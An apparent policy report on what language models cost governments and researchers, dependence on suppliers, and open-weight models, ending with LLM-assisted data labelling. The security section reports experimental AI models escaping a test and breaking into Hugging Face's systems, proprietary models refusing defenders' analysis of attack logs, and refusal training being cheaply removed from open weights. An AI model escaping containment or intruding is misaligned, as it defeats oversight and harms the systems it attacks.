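A rough calculation shows when a shared platform costs less than a licence for each user. In this example, a government with 26,500 staff can either pay $191 per user per year or run Mistral Medium 3.5 on groups of four H100 GPUs. Microsoft Azure charged $6.98 an hour per GPU in Patil's tests, so running one group all year would cost about $245,000. If speed falls in proportion to model size, Patil's results for Llama 3.1 8B imply about 1,500 output tokens a second per group.

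The platform also needs a team, assumed here to cost $500,000 a year, and one spare group in case another fails. Its annual cost is:

platform cost = $500,000 + (working groups + 1) × $245,000

The questions are the same length as in the office chatbot example. All of them arrive within eight hours, and the busiest periods have twice the average load. The last row of the table uses OpenAI's current offer to American agencies, which is half the normal API price.

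| Way of paying | 2,650 staff ask 20 questions a day | 26,500 staff ask 2 questions a day | 26,500 staff ask 20 questions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence at $191 per user | $0.51 million | $5.06 million | $5.06 million |
| Shared platform | $0.99 million | $0.99 million | $2.46 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra by the token, at half price | $0.08 million | $0.08 million | $0.84 million |

When only a tenth of the staff use AI, licences cost half as much as the platform, because the platform needs a team and GPUs even when few people use it. The platform becomes cheaper at about 6,500 users if each asks 20 questions a day. If everyone has a licence but asks only two questions a day, the government pays five times as much as it would for the platform.

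Paying by the token is the cheapest option in all three cases. Even without the half-price discount, Astra would cost $1.67 million in the busiest case, less than the platform. The platform compares even less favorably with 1,000 reasoning tokens per question. The busiest case would then cost about $3.2 million using Astra with the discount and about $8.3 million using the platform, because it would need many more GPUs.

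A government could run its platform more cheaply than this. A mixture-of-experts model would process more tokens on the same GPUs, and buying the GPUs could cost less than renting them around the clock. Office hours take up only about 20% of the year, so the GPUs could also label archives at night for little more than the price of electricity. Still, a government that builds a platform for office chat should expect to pay extra for confidentiality and control.

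### Why pooling lowers the cost

If a government has already decided to run its own models, one shared platform costs much less than a separate one for each ministry. Suppose the 26,500 staff are split equally among eight ministries and each person asks 20 questions a day. If each ministry builds its own platform, it needs a team, one working group of GPUs and one spare, which together cost $0.99 million. The eight platforms cost $7.9 million in total, compared with $2.46 million for a shared one.

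About $3.5 million of the saving comes from employing one team instead of eight. The rest comes from needing eight groups of GPUs instead of sixteen, mainly because eight ministries can share one spare group.

Pooling also raises utilisation, which lowers the cost of each token. A rush in one ministry may come at a quiet time in another, so ministries that share capacity need less to spare than they would separately. But ministries in the same country keep similar office hours, so pooling doesn't help use the capacity that sits idle at night.

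Herbert and colleagues note that Dutch government organisations can decide for themselves whether to use Vlam-chat, so its operator, SSC-ICT, still has to persuade ministries to join. It therefore has to invest before it knows how many users will share the cost, which makes advance commitments valuable. Cunéo and colleagues recommend that France draw up and fund a multi-year plan to pool GPUs and hosting.

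### Do civil servants use the in-house tools?

Many staff use the chatbots their public bodies provide, but the evidence comes mostly from people who chose to answer surveys. In an April 2026 Dutch survey, 82% of 285 respondents used Vlam-chat at least once a week, 77% reported that it made them more efficient, and the average satisfaction score was 7.1. Respondents also asked for chat histories and internet search, which commercial chatbots already offer.

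France has published a more thorough evaluation of its assistant. The government's public reform agency, DITP, surveyed testers in the finance and justice ministries, interviewed 19 of them and ran three focus groups. According to DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), half of the finance ministry respondents used the assistant at least once a week, and another 41% at least once a month. Across both ministries, 75% found it useful for their work and 65% would recommend it to a colleague.

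These figures probably overstate its popularity. The finance ministry survey had 1,359 responses in December 2025 but only 465 in June, and people who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer. The respondents were also unusual, since 86% belonged to the civil service's highest grade and only 20% were new to AI.

Because of the assistant, 56% of respondents used tools such as ChatGPT less often at work, although 57% thought other AI tools met their needs better. One tester found ChatGPT's answers fuller and better structured. The most common obstacle was a lack of trust in the assistant's answers.

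Two-thirds of respondents thought the assistant saved them time, but about half of those put the saving at less than an hour a week. DITP also timed 33 volunteers in the focus groups. In each session, some wrote an email without the assistant and then a summary of a six-page document with it, while the others wrote the summary without it and the email with it. Two people graded the results out of 20.

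| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Grade without AI | Grade with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a chain of emails | 21 minutes | 19 minutes | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summary of a document | 33 minutes | 28 minutes | 14.15 | 15.43 |

Each comparison is between two different groups of about 16 people, so a few fast or slow writers could explain the differences. DITP warns against applying the results to the whole civil service.

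If the difference for summaries is real, an employee who writes one summary a week would save about four hours a year. At $50 an hour, that is worth $200, slightly more than the old $191 licence. For staff who write summaries every day, the quality of the tool would matter much more than its price.

Specialised tools may save more time. Cunéo and colleagues report that a document search tool helped staff at a French public service programme cut their average response time to users from 19 days to three. They also report that the finance ministry's lawyers halved the time they spent searching for documents. Neither result had a comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

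Official tools have not stopped people from using others. In DITP's *Perception des agents publics sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail* (2026), 55% of the public employees surveyed used AI tools outside the official framework, and only 31% had received training from their employer. The survey may have attracted enthusiasts, since 89% of respondents already used AI at work. But a ministry that wants to keep confidential text out of public chatbots needs an alternative that its staff consider good enough.

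### Do discounts make governments dependent?

A company that charges a government almost nothing may be trying to secure it as a long-term customer. Employees get used to one chatbot, write instructions for it and build their procedures around it. When the discount ends, switching means retraining staff and retesting those procedures, so the company can raise its price by nearly as much as switching would cost.

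A discount can also weaken the alternatives. In the calculation above, a shared platform costs $93 per user when all 26,500 staff use it heavily and $373 when only a tenth of them do. If nearly everyone uses a discounted ChatGPT, a government platform will look expensive and may close, which would weaken the government's position in the next negotiation.

French ministers make a broader argument about sovereignty. Announcing the €655 million plan, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said France should not "depend on the goodwill of certain partners" who could cut off its access, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026).

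When reporters asked whether the $1 price would make agencies loyal to OpenAI, a GSA official answered that no agency had to renew after the first year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is giving ChatGPT Enterprise to the executive branch workforce for $1*. The current agreement has no minimum order, and GSA has invited other AI companies to make similar offers. Agencies also get a better model now than most could run themselves, and avoid buying GPUs that may be too small for the next one.

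Prices so far support GSA's position. OpenAI could have returned to $191 per user after the $1 year, but its new terms cost much less for the 1,000-person agency in the earlier example. This is only one renewal, though, and OpenAI still faces competition. The right to leave is also worth less to an agency that has no other tool ready.

Governments that use European platforms still depend on suppliers. The French trial relied on Mistral for the model and on Outscale for the machines. DINUM's director told the Assemblée nationale that the state must be able to replace any part of its digital systems, partly in case a supplier becomes a monopoly or goes bankrupt. DINUM has only about 250 staff and a budget of around €55 million for all its work, so it cannot build everything itself. Open weights make it easier to switch suppliers, because another company can host the same model, but the government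 still needs someone to run it.

The discounts are worth taking if agencies prepare to switch suppliers. Cunéo and colleagues want the French state to write standard contract clauses that protect a buyer's ownership of its data and its ability to change supplier. SSC-ICT's API uses OpenAI's request format, so a ministry's programmers can move an application between SSC-ICT and OpenAI with few changes. An American agency could save its prompts and a few hundred typical tasks with approved answers, then test a competitor's model and an open-weight one on them every year. By the time its discount expires in December 2028, it would know how much quality it would lose by switching.

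## Can access be withdrawn or become dearer?

A company that sells a proprietary model can raise its price, turn customers away or withdraw the model, and a customer who objects can only switch to another model. Nobody can take back weights that a team has already downloaded, but the team can still lose access to later versions, cheap hosting, affordable hardware and permission to use the model at work. Permission is the least certain of these for American users of Chinese models, because US civilian agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek and members of Congress want wider bans.

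### What a download secures

Some licences protect the user better than others. Apache 2.0 grants rights that are "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so Alibaba could not cancel them for a Qwen model it has already released. Meta can end a Llama 3.1 user's licence if the user breaks its terms. Any developer can set stricter terms for its next model, and some have. New Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to a joint report by two US congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

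A team that uses an open-weight model through a hosting company can save its own copy, even if it has no machine that could run the model. The smallest version of Ergo is 626 GB and fits on an ordinary one-terabyte disk. If every host dropped the model, the team could rent GPUs and load its copy. For teams that own their GPUs, replacing them has become much more expensive.

### How access to proprietary models changes

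OpenAI's flagship has become much more expensive since 2025. The last column shows what the earlier job of labelling 100,000 newspaper articles would cost at list prices.

| Flagship | Price as of | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 100,000 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | $1.25 | $10 | $425 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | $5 | $30 | $1,650 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | $10 | $50 | $3,250 |
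| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $2,600 |

The newer models are far more capable, but a team that was content with GPT-5 did not need them. Prices for a fixed level of quality have fallen steeply. Mozilla calculates that the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 became roughly 60 times cheaper in 45 months, which means the price halved every seven or eight months.

A company can also raise the price of a model that people already use. In June 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Flash left preview, Google doubled the input price to $0.30 per million tokens and raised the output price without reasoning from $0.60 to $2.50. The bill for the 100,000 articles would have risen from $48 to about $103.

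Providers refuse to sell to some customers. Anthropic already refused customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations anywhere that are more than half owned by companies based there. If a Chinese company bought a European laboratory, the laboratory would lose access to Claude but could keep running an open-weight model it had already downloaded.

Disputes between a supplier and a government can affect customers too. In early 2026 the US government moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a disagreement over the company's limits on military use of Claude. JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advised federal contractors to list every use of Anthropic's technology, check which were tied to defence contracts, and plan how to stop or separate them. A university with a defence contract would have had to do the same, even if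 it used Claude only to label newspaper articles.

Developers also withhold some models from general release. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release generally because of its hacking abilities. Such restrictions hardly matter for labelling, where much weaker models do well, and researchers lose more when a company retires an old version.

### DeepSeek's price rise

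Prices for open-weight models can also rise. On 6 August 2026 DeepSeek was telling customers to expect a "significant" increase, according to Rao's *DeepSeek is preparing users for a big price hike* (2026). PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels* (2026) reported that the new prices took effect ten days later. According to Rai's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026), the price of a million output tokens from V4 Flash rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak times and $0.66 at other times. Mozilla counts this as the first rise in the list price of an open model.

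The increase matters most to users who generate a lot of text. In the earlier example, CUNY's students generated 22.5 billion output tokens a year, which cost about $20,000 at V4 Pro's old price. On DeepSeek's own service, the same output would now cost $45,000 off-peak and $89,000 at peak times.

CUNY does not have to pay that price, because it buys from other companies that host the same weights. Competition between hosts limits what a developer can charge, but it cannot keep the price below the cost of running the model. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and are supported by state funds and subsidised computing. If DeepSeek's old price was below cost, other hosts may not be able to offer it for long either.

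Even the peak price does not justify buying a graphics card to replace V4 Flash. At 114 million tokens a month, two-thirds of them output, the monthly API bill rises to $117. A $5,000 card would take about four years to pay for itself, even if labour were free.

### A few suppliers, mostly Chinese

Buyers of proprietary models depend on very few companies. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handle about 88% of US enterprises' API use in finished products.

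Open-weight models have more developers, but the most popular models are Chinese. Chinese companies dominate OpenRouter's rankings and lead in the models that others build on. Alibaba's Qwen was the largest model family on the download site Hugging Face in March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a study by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China.

Two sites where people find these models have also changed owners. Stripe, a payments company, bought OpenRouter for $7.5 billion in August 2026, and Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face in September (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Nvidia could now remove models from Hugging Face or charge for downloads, but it has little reason to, since it sells the GPUs on which people run them.

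Chinese developers publish weights partly because it suits China's circumstances. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe China's open-weight policy as a response to constraints such as a shortage of computing power. They expect Beijing to let developers release basic models freely, review the security of the most advanced ones, and keep the most sensitive for use inside China. Developers can also choose to hold back weights. Moonshot AI sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for weeks before it published the weights, and it has no obligation to publish the weights of its next models.

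On 16 October 2026, China proposed formal export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply to companies that install a restricted model abroad, but not to foreigners who use a model through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

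The draft would not affect weights that a laboratory has already downloaded. However, even with a simplified licence, the government could delay or refuse the release of a strong new model. By Raschka's measure, a team that had to replace Kimi K3.1 Pro with Ergo, the best American open-weight model, would be using a model about 84 days behind. That is tolerable for most research, but the gap could widen or narrow with the next releases.

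### Bans on government systems

US restrictions on DeepSeek began with government devices. Texas, New York and Virginia had imposed them by February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). One state's order also covers contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state wireless network, so a visiting researcher who downloaded DeepSeek's weights over that network would break the order.

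The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further and ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they have, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which gives details from the official notice, DHS dated the order 24 July and published it on 20 October. Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. If that period began on the date of the order, it ended four weeks before DHS published the order.

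Most of DHS's reasons are about DeepSeek's own service, which has servers in China, collects personal data when users open accounts, and has an iPhone app with security flaws. Only the warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" applies to weights on an agency's own machine. The order still seems broad enough to cover a text classifier that a contractor fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that agencies may also struggle to find such products. The order does not apply to private use.

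### Should the United States restrict Chinese models more widely?

The House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These are among 12 recommendations that Smalley (2026) summarises in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. A separate bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep all models from countries classed as foreign adversaries out of federal systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

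The committees compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that models are harder to trace than equipment, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that widespread dependence gives the Chinese government leverage, whether or not the government uses it.

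The comparison fits a model that writes software or handles customers inside a large company's products, but it fits a model used in a labelling script much less well, because a team can replace that model by changing a few lines of code and validating the new one.

The Trump administration has so far preferred lighter measures. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October they had not listed any company over claims that it copied American models by training on their output. Listing a company might not stop people using its published weights. Z.ai (Zhipu) is already on the list, yet CUNY uses two of its models. *Trump administration weighs forcing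 US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models.

Software companies want to keep their choice of models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models and argued that lower AI costs benefit every industry (Dille, 2026). Its chief executive, Espinel (2026), had written in August that customers expect to choose between open-weight and proprietary models, and that the question for governments is whether customers will still be able to. An industry letter that Microsoft published in July said that open weights create competition and keep customers from depending on one provider.

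These companies may be right about prices even though they profit from cheap models. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) makes a better objection, that the July letter does not mention China. A general case for open weights does not answer worries about Chinese models. Both sides agree on one remedy, more American open-weight models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese models.

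### The security case against releasing weights

Some people want limits on powerful open-weight models from any country. A company that finds a criminal using its API can close the account and improve its filters, but it can do neither once it has published the weights. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is also stored in its weights, so anyone who has them can train it away with examples of compliant answers. The House committees put the computing cost at a few thousand dollars.

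The danger has become more concrete in 2026. The committees cite a September finding by an American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. A capability that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April was therefore free to download five months later. The committees also cite public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks.

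Developers' own testing gives little reassurance. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four testing practices it proposes, while most met none. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

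Defenders of open weights reply that the risk of a release depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already do. The World Economic Forum article makes this argument, citing an incident in July 2026 in which experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Leading proprietary models refused to analyse the attack records because the work looked like hacking, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. The article's author works for Reflection, which signed the July letter, but the example is still a good one. However, proprietary companies could also solve the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted model.

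How much risk an open-weight release adds depends on the model. An open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would probably add a great deal, while one like Gemma 4 26B, which labels survey answers on a laptop, adds almost none. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes rules along these lines, under which developers would release more capable models only after showing that release is safe. Such rules would not affect the models most researchers use. They would have to apply before release, because controls on published weights are of limited use. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints.

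### What each outcome would mean for a current user

Suppose a laboratory or ministry already uses a Chinese open-weight model. The consequences depend on whether it runs the model itself:

| Outcome | Self-hosted model | Model bought from a hosting company |
|---|---|---|
| The developer raises its price | No effect | Compare other hosts |
| China blocks new releases | The current model keeps working but falls behind | The same, until hosts drop the model |
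| The US bars Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work | Agencies and contractors must stop using it on the work covered | The same |
| The US makes companies disclose their use | Companies covered by the rule must publish it | The same |
| The US forbids American companies to host Chinese models | The copy still runs, but the wording decides whether using it is legal | Move to a foreign host or another model |
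| Governments restrict only the most powerful new weights | No effect on the current model | Probably no effect on the current model |

A European ministry could keep running a Chinese model on its own machines despite an American ban, but it could lose access to one it buys through Amazon. An American university might have to separate projects covered by the ban from its other work. Most federal research money reaches universities as grants, so a ban that covered only contracts would leave many universities free to keep using Chinese models.

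A team that has to give up a model halfway through a project should use the new model to relabel the texts already labelled, so that the switch does not create an artificial jump in the results. Validating the new model may well take longer than running it, unless the team has already tested a backup from a developer in another country.

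## Who can now produce datasets with the help of AI?

A small research team can now use a language model to label 100,000 newspaper articles, which would take one person about four years of full-time reading. Running the model adds little to the budget. But the team still needs the texts, a codebook, a hand-labelled sample, and staff to run the project. The cost of these has fallen much less, and a team's ability to produce a dataset that others can rely on depends largely on whether it can afford them.

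### Where the money goes

Before language models, researchers who could not afford trained coders often hired crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a few cents each. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average. It cost less than a third of a cent per label, about one-thirtieth of what a crowd worker cost. The study measured accuracy against labels from trained research assistants, so it still needed trained coders.

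The table shows a rough budget for labelling the 100,000 articles discussed earlier. It assumes that a person needs four minutes per article, that coders cost $25 an hour and researchers $50, and that the texts come from a free public archive.

| Part of the project | One person labels each article | Claude Haiku 5.5 labels each article |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the texts | $0 | $0 |
| Codebook (two weeks of a researcher's time) | $4,000 | $4,000 |
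| Labelling all the articles | $166,700 | $33 |
| Checks on 500 articles | $800 for a second coder | $1,700 for two coders |
| Other staff time (three weeks) | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $177,500 | $11,700 |

Labelling falls from 94% of the budget to 0.3%. Using a model at half the price would save $16, while already having a good codebook would save $4,000. Even with Claude Fable 5.2 at list price, the model would account for 18% of the budget.

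Access to the texts can cost more than everything else. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended the free access that had let academics collect up to ten million tweets a month. Newspaper archives often charge for bulk downloads or forbid them. EU copyright law lets research organisations mine texts they can lawfully read, but doesn't entitle them to republish the articles with the labels they have added.

Running language models is still expensive for some very large jobs. Central banks can now collect the prices of individual products from online shops, but they need to sort the products into official categories before they can measure inflation. The BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, calls the time and cost of doing this with language models prohibitive (*Project Spectrum*, 2026).

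### How 500 checks correct 100,000 labels

A team can use a small hand-labelled sample to correct the results from a much larger set of model labels. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to plan a study around it. For the share of texts that have a certain label, the formula is:

corrected share = model's share in all texts + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

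Each label counts as 1 if the text has it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model labels 23.6% of 100,000 articles as negative in tone. The team draws 500 articles at random, labels them by hand and compares the results:

| | Model: negative | Model: not negative |
|---|---|---|
| Human: negative | 90 | 10 |
| Human: not negative | 28 | 372 |

The difference is zero for the 462 articles on which the human and the model agree. It is +1 for the 10 negative articles that the model missed and −1 for the 28 articles it wrongly labeled negative. The average is therefore (10 − 28) ÷ 500, or −3.6 percentage points, and the corrected share is 23.6% − 3.6% = 20%.

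The margin of error has two parts, one for the texts and one for the checks:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of model labels ÷ number of texts + variance of differences ÷ number of checks)

The variance of the model's labels is 0.236 × 0.764, or about 0.18. The variance of the differences is 38 ÷ 500 − 0.036², or about 0.075. This gives:

1.96 × √(0.18 ÷ 100,000 + 0.075 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.024

The true share is therefore probably between 17.6% and 22.4%, which excludes the model's original estimate of 23.6%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the checks, so the margin would still be 2.4 points if the team labelled a million articles instead of 100,000.

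The 500 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 20%, but with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Without a model, the team would have to label about 1,060 articles by hand to reduce that margin to 2.4 points. The model saves about 560 hand labels, or $1,900 at the coding rates above.

### Why a better model needs fewer checks

If the model makes fewer mistakes, more of the differences are zero, so their variance falls. The table shows how many checks the team needs for a margin of 2.4 points when 20% of the articles are negative.

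| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Checks needed | With the model's labels weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| Twice as many errors | 80% | 14% | 980 | 690 |
| The example | 90% | 7% | 500 | 415 |
| Half as many errors | 95% | 3.5% | 250 | 230 |

With the simple formula, a model that is right 85% of the time saves almost no hand labeling, and a less accurate model can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. The last column uses a refined version that multiplies the model's labels by a weight below 1 when they are unreliable. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that this version reduces the number of hand labels needed by roughly the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. In the example the squared correlation is 0.61, so the team needs about 61% fewer hand labels than without a model.

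The team can therefore work out whether an expensive model is worth its price. If Fable made half as many errors as Haiku, it would save 250 checks, or about $830 of coders' time. At list price, Fable costs nearly $2,600 more than Haiku, so it would be cheaper to use Haiku and pay coders for the extra checks. With batch and caching discounts, the difference falls to about $630, and Fable would be cheaper overall.

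*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts label 5–10% of the texts. This works poorly for very large or very small collections, because precision depends mainly on the number of texts labeled, not the percentage. For 100,000 articles, 5% means labeling 5,000, which gives a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points, more precision than many studies need. For 1,000 articles, it means labeling 50, with a margin of about eight points.

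Comparing two groups takes more checks. In the earlier example of two parties' statements on immigration, the model raised more false alarms for one party, so the team has to correct each party's share separately. With 500 checks per party and a model like the one above, the margin of error for the difference between the two shares is about 3.4 percentage points.

A rare label also needs more care, because if only 1% of the articles have it, a random sample of 500 will contain about five of them. The team can check a larger share of the articles that the model flagged, as long as it also checks some of the others and weights each article to account for its chance of being drawn. Baumann and colleagues note that one such method remains valid however biased the model is, as long as the team knows every text's chance of selection and none is zero. As with a test set, the sample shouldn't include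 the articles that the team used to choose its prompt.

According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), using the model's full set of probabilities can make the correction more efficient than using the top label alone. This can reduce the work further, and open-weight models make these probabilities available.

### When the human labels are wrong too

The correction treats human labels as the truth, but coders make mistakes. In many projects, two coders label a sample and an expert settles their disagreements. This misses the texts on which both coders made the same mistake.

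In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) propose that the expert also review a random share of the texts on which the coders agreed. The expert's labels correct the coders' labels, which in turn correct the model's. In simulations and a test on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, this method reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels.

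That is equivalent to having roughly a quarter to a half more expert labels. In one simulated set-up with 50,000 texts, two coders each labelled about 5,000 and the expert reviewed about 1,250 of these. The method makes most sense for teams that already have double-coded texts. A team without coders' labels would probably do better to pay the expert to label a few hundred more texts.

### Norway's household spending

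National statistical offices have to sort huge numbers of short descriptions into official categories, and confidentiality rules often prevent them from sending the descriptions to an outside company. Statistics Norway wanted to sort purchases from its household survey into about 300 categories of COICOP, the international classification of spending. *Large language models for COICOP classification in Norway's household budget survey* (2026) describes its experiments.

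In 2025, the free version of ChatGPT was about as accurate as a human coder, but the office could send it only non-sensitive data. On its own machines, the office used a search program to find likely categories, then a language model to choose between them. These machines could run only smaller models, which performed less well.

Statistics Norway's results improved significantly when it fine-tuned the search step and used larger models. It tested the larger models with open data on SSPCloud, a shared platform run by Insee, the French statistical office. Its summary gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear. But the case does show that free weights are of limited use to an office without the GPUs to run them.

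France's statistical office has a similar problem. For its last household survey, staff coded nearly 70,000 different descriptions by hand into almost 900 categories, according to *Automating Household Expenditure Coding in Official Statistics* (2026). The office has since cut the staff available for this work. Open-weight models gave competitive results for broader categories, but the detailed ones remain harder.

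### Relabelling French businesses

Insee, France's national statistics office, assigns every business a code from NACE, the EU's classification of economic activities, with the help of a small classifier trained on 2.7 million examples. When the EU revised NACE, the codes on those examples became out of date, so Insee used open-weight models to rebuild a training set of more than two million labels.

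An official table was enough to convert 1.3 million of them, because each one's old code had exactly one successor. The old codes of the other 1.4 million had been split, usually into two to five new ones. Insee's *NACE Rév. 2.1 update* (2025) reports that experts labelled about 27,000 of these by hand and that this was still not enough to train a new classifier.

Insee therefore gave each business's description to a language model, along with the possible new codes and the official notes on each one. The model had to choose from that list. The office ran Qwen3.6 35B with and without reasoning, ran Gemma 4 26B, and took a majority vote. It then compared the results with about 30,000 labels from some 25 experts:

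| Method | Agreement with experts | Descriptions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 75.2% | 13 |
| Qwen3.6 35B with reasoning | 75.7% | About 1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 75.2% | 8 |
| Majority vote of all three | 78.3% | Requires all three runs |

At these speeds, Qwen takes about 21 hours to process a million descriptions, or 12 days with reasoning turned on. Reasoning improved agreement by only half a point, so an office with little time could turn it off.

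The official conversion table made a much bigger difference. When Insee replaced it with a search for similar categories, Qwen's agreement with the experts fell from 75.3% to 65.3%. No choice among these models would have made up for a missing table. Statisticians had prepared both the table and the notes before any model was used. In about 10% of cases, however, the list of codes from the table did not include the right new one, mostly because the business's old code had been wrong.

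Insee used language models to relabel about a million businesses, then trained its classifier on these and the 1.3 million whose codes it had converted with a table. The new classifier was about 80% accurate on a representative test, which matched the old classifier's performance on the old codes, according to Insee's *Recoding NACE 2.0 to NACE 2.1 with LLMs* (2026).

The 20% error rate, which sounds high for official statistics, includes some apparent errors that are matters of judgement. When three of the experts labelled the same businesses independently, all three agreed on only 62% of them. The models' confidence scores did not help to find the real errors, because the scores were about as high for wrong labels as for correct ones.

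Insee's approach could also help the central banks avoid their cost problem. The large models label the training data once, and a small, cheap classifier then does the daily classification.

Other offices managed without a large model or found it no more accurate than a small one. Denmark relied mainly on the conversion table and keyword rules. Finland tested an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud against its own small classifier. *Nordic Approaches to AI-Supported Economic Activity Classification after NACE Rev. 2.1*, by Nielsen, Møller and colleagues, reports that both were about 72% accurate. The OpenAI model needed no training examples, which helps with rare activities. The small classifier was cheap and under the office's control, whereas the paper warns that the future cost of language models is hard to predict.

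### The AIML4OS prototypes

Not every smaller statistical office can build what Insee has built, so sixteen EU countries are sharing the work through AIML4OS, a four-year EU project that began in April 2024. The project publishes code and training material and lets offices experiment on Insee's platform. Its sponsor, Frankie Kay, explains in the project's *Newsletter #6* that statistical offices have limited and often shrinking resources.

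In June 2025 staff from several offices met in Lisbon for two days and built three prototypes with language models. One summarises statistical reports in the local language and English. Another extracts figures such as revenue, number of employees and carbon emissions from companies' annual reports. The third checks whether a company's website contains information such as job vacancies, which could feed into labour statistics.

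None of the prototypes is ready for regular use. *WP12 LLM prototype A* (Engdahl, 2026) states that there was no time for formal evaluation and that the team tried the extraction tool on only a handful of reports. The prototypes show that staff can build a working tool within two days if someone else provides the GPUs, models and technical support. Establishing that the resulting data are accurate enough to publish would still take hand-labelled checks and more time.

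*Build your own open-source text analysis tools* (2025), from Italy's statistical office, Istat, also describes non-commercial platforms with shared GPUs, such as SSPCloud, as increasingly attractive for heavy computing.

### A labour survey for ten dollars

The best evidence that cheap models can help a statistics office with little money comes from Zambia. Interviewers for its labour survey must choose each person's occupation from 436 codes and their industry from 419, using codebooks of more than 300 pages each. *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence* (Rossow, Edison and colleagues, 2025) compared the interviewers' codes for 1,000 people with those of several models. Senior staff at the statistics agency supplied the reference codes.

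OpenAI's GPT-5 nano matched the reference 11 percentage points more often than the interviewers did for occupations, and 14 points more often for industries. It cost $1.07 per 1,000 people, or less than $10 for a year's survey. Rossow and colleagues estimate that using the model would save 43 working days at headquarters and 130 in the field. Coding the jobs of nearly four million people in the census, which had been too much work to do by hand, would cost about $4,250.

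The only open-weight model in the test, Llama 3.1 70B, was weaker on industries. It was already a year old, and a newer one might have done better.

Recoding Zambia's 2022 survey with GPT-5 mini also raised the estimated share of people in service occupations from 27.7% to 32.8% and lowered manufacturing's share of jobs from 9.4% to 7.7%. These shares are not corrected for the model's errors, and in the earlier test its detailed code differed from the reference for more than a third of the people. Many such errors stay within the same broad group and so don't affect these shares. Having experts code a few hundred randomly chosen people from the 2022 survey would show how much of the change is real.

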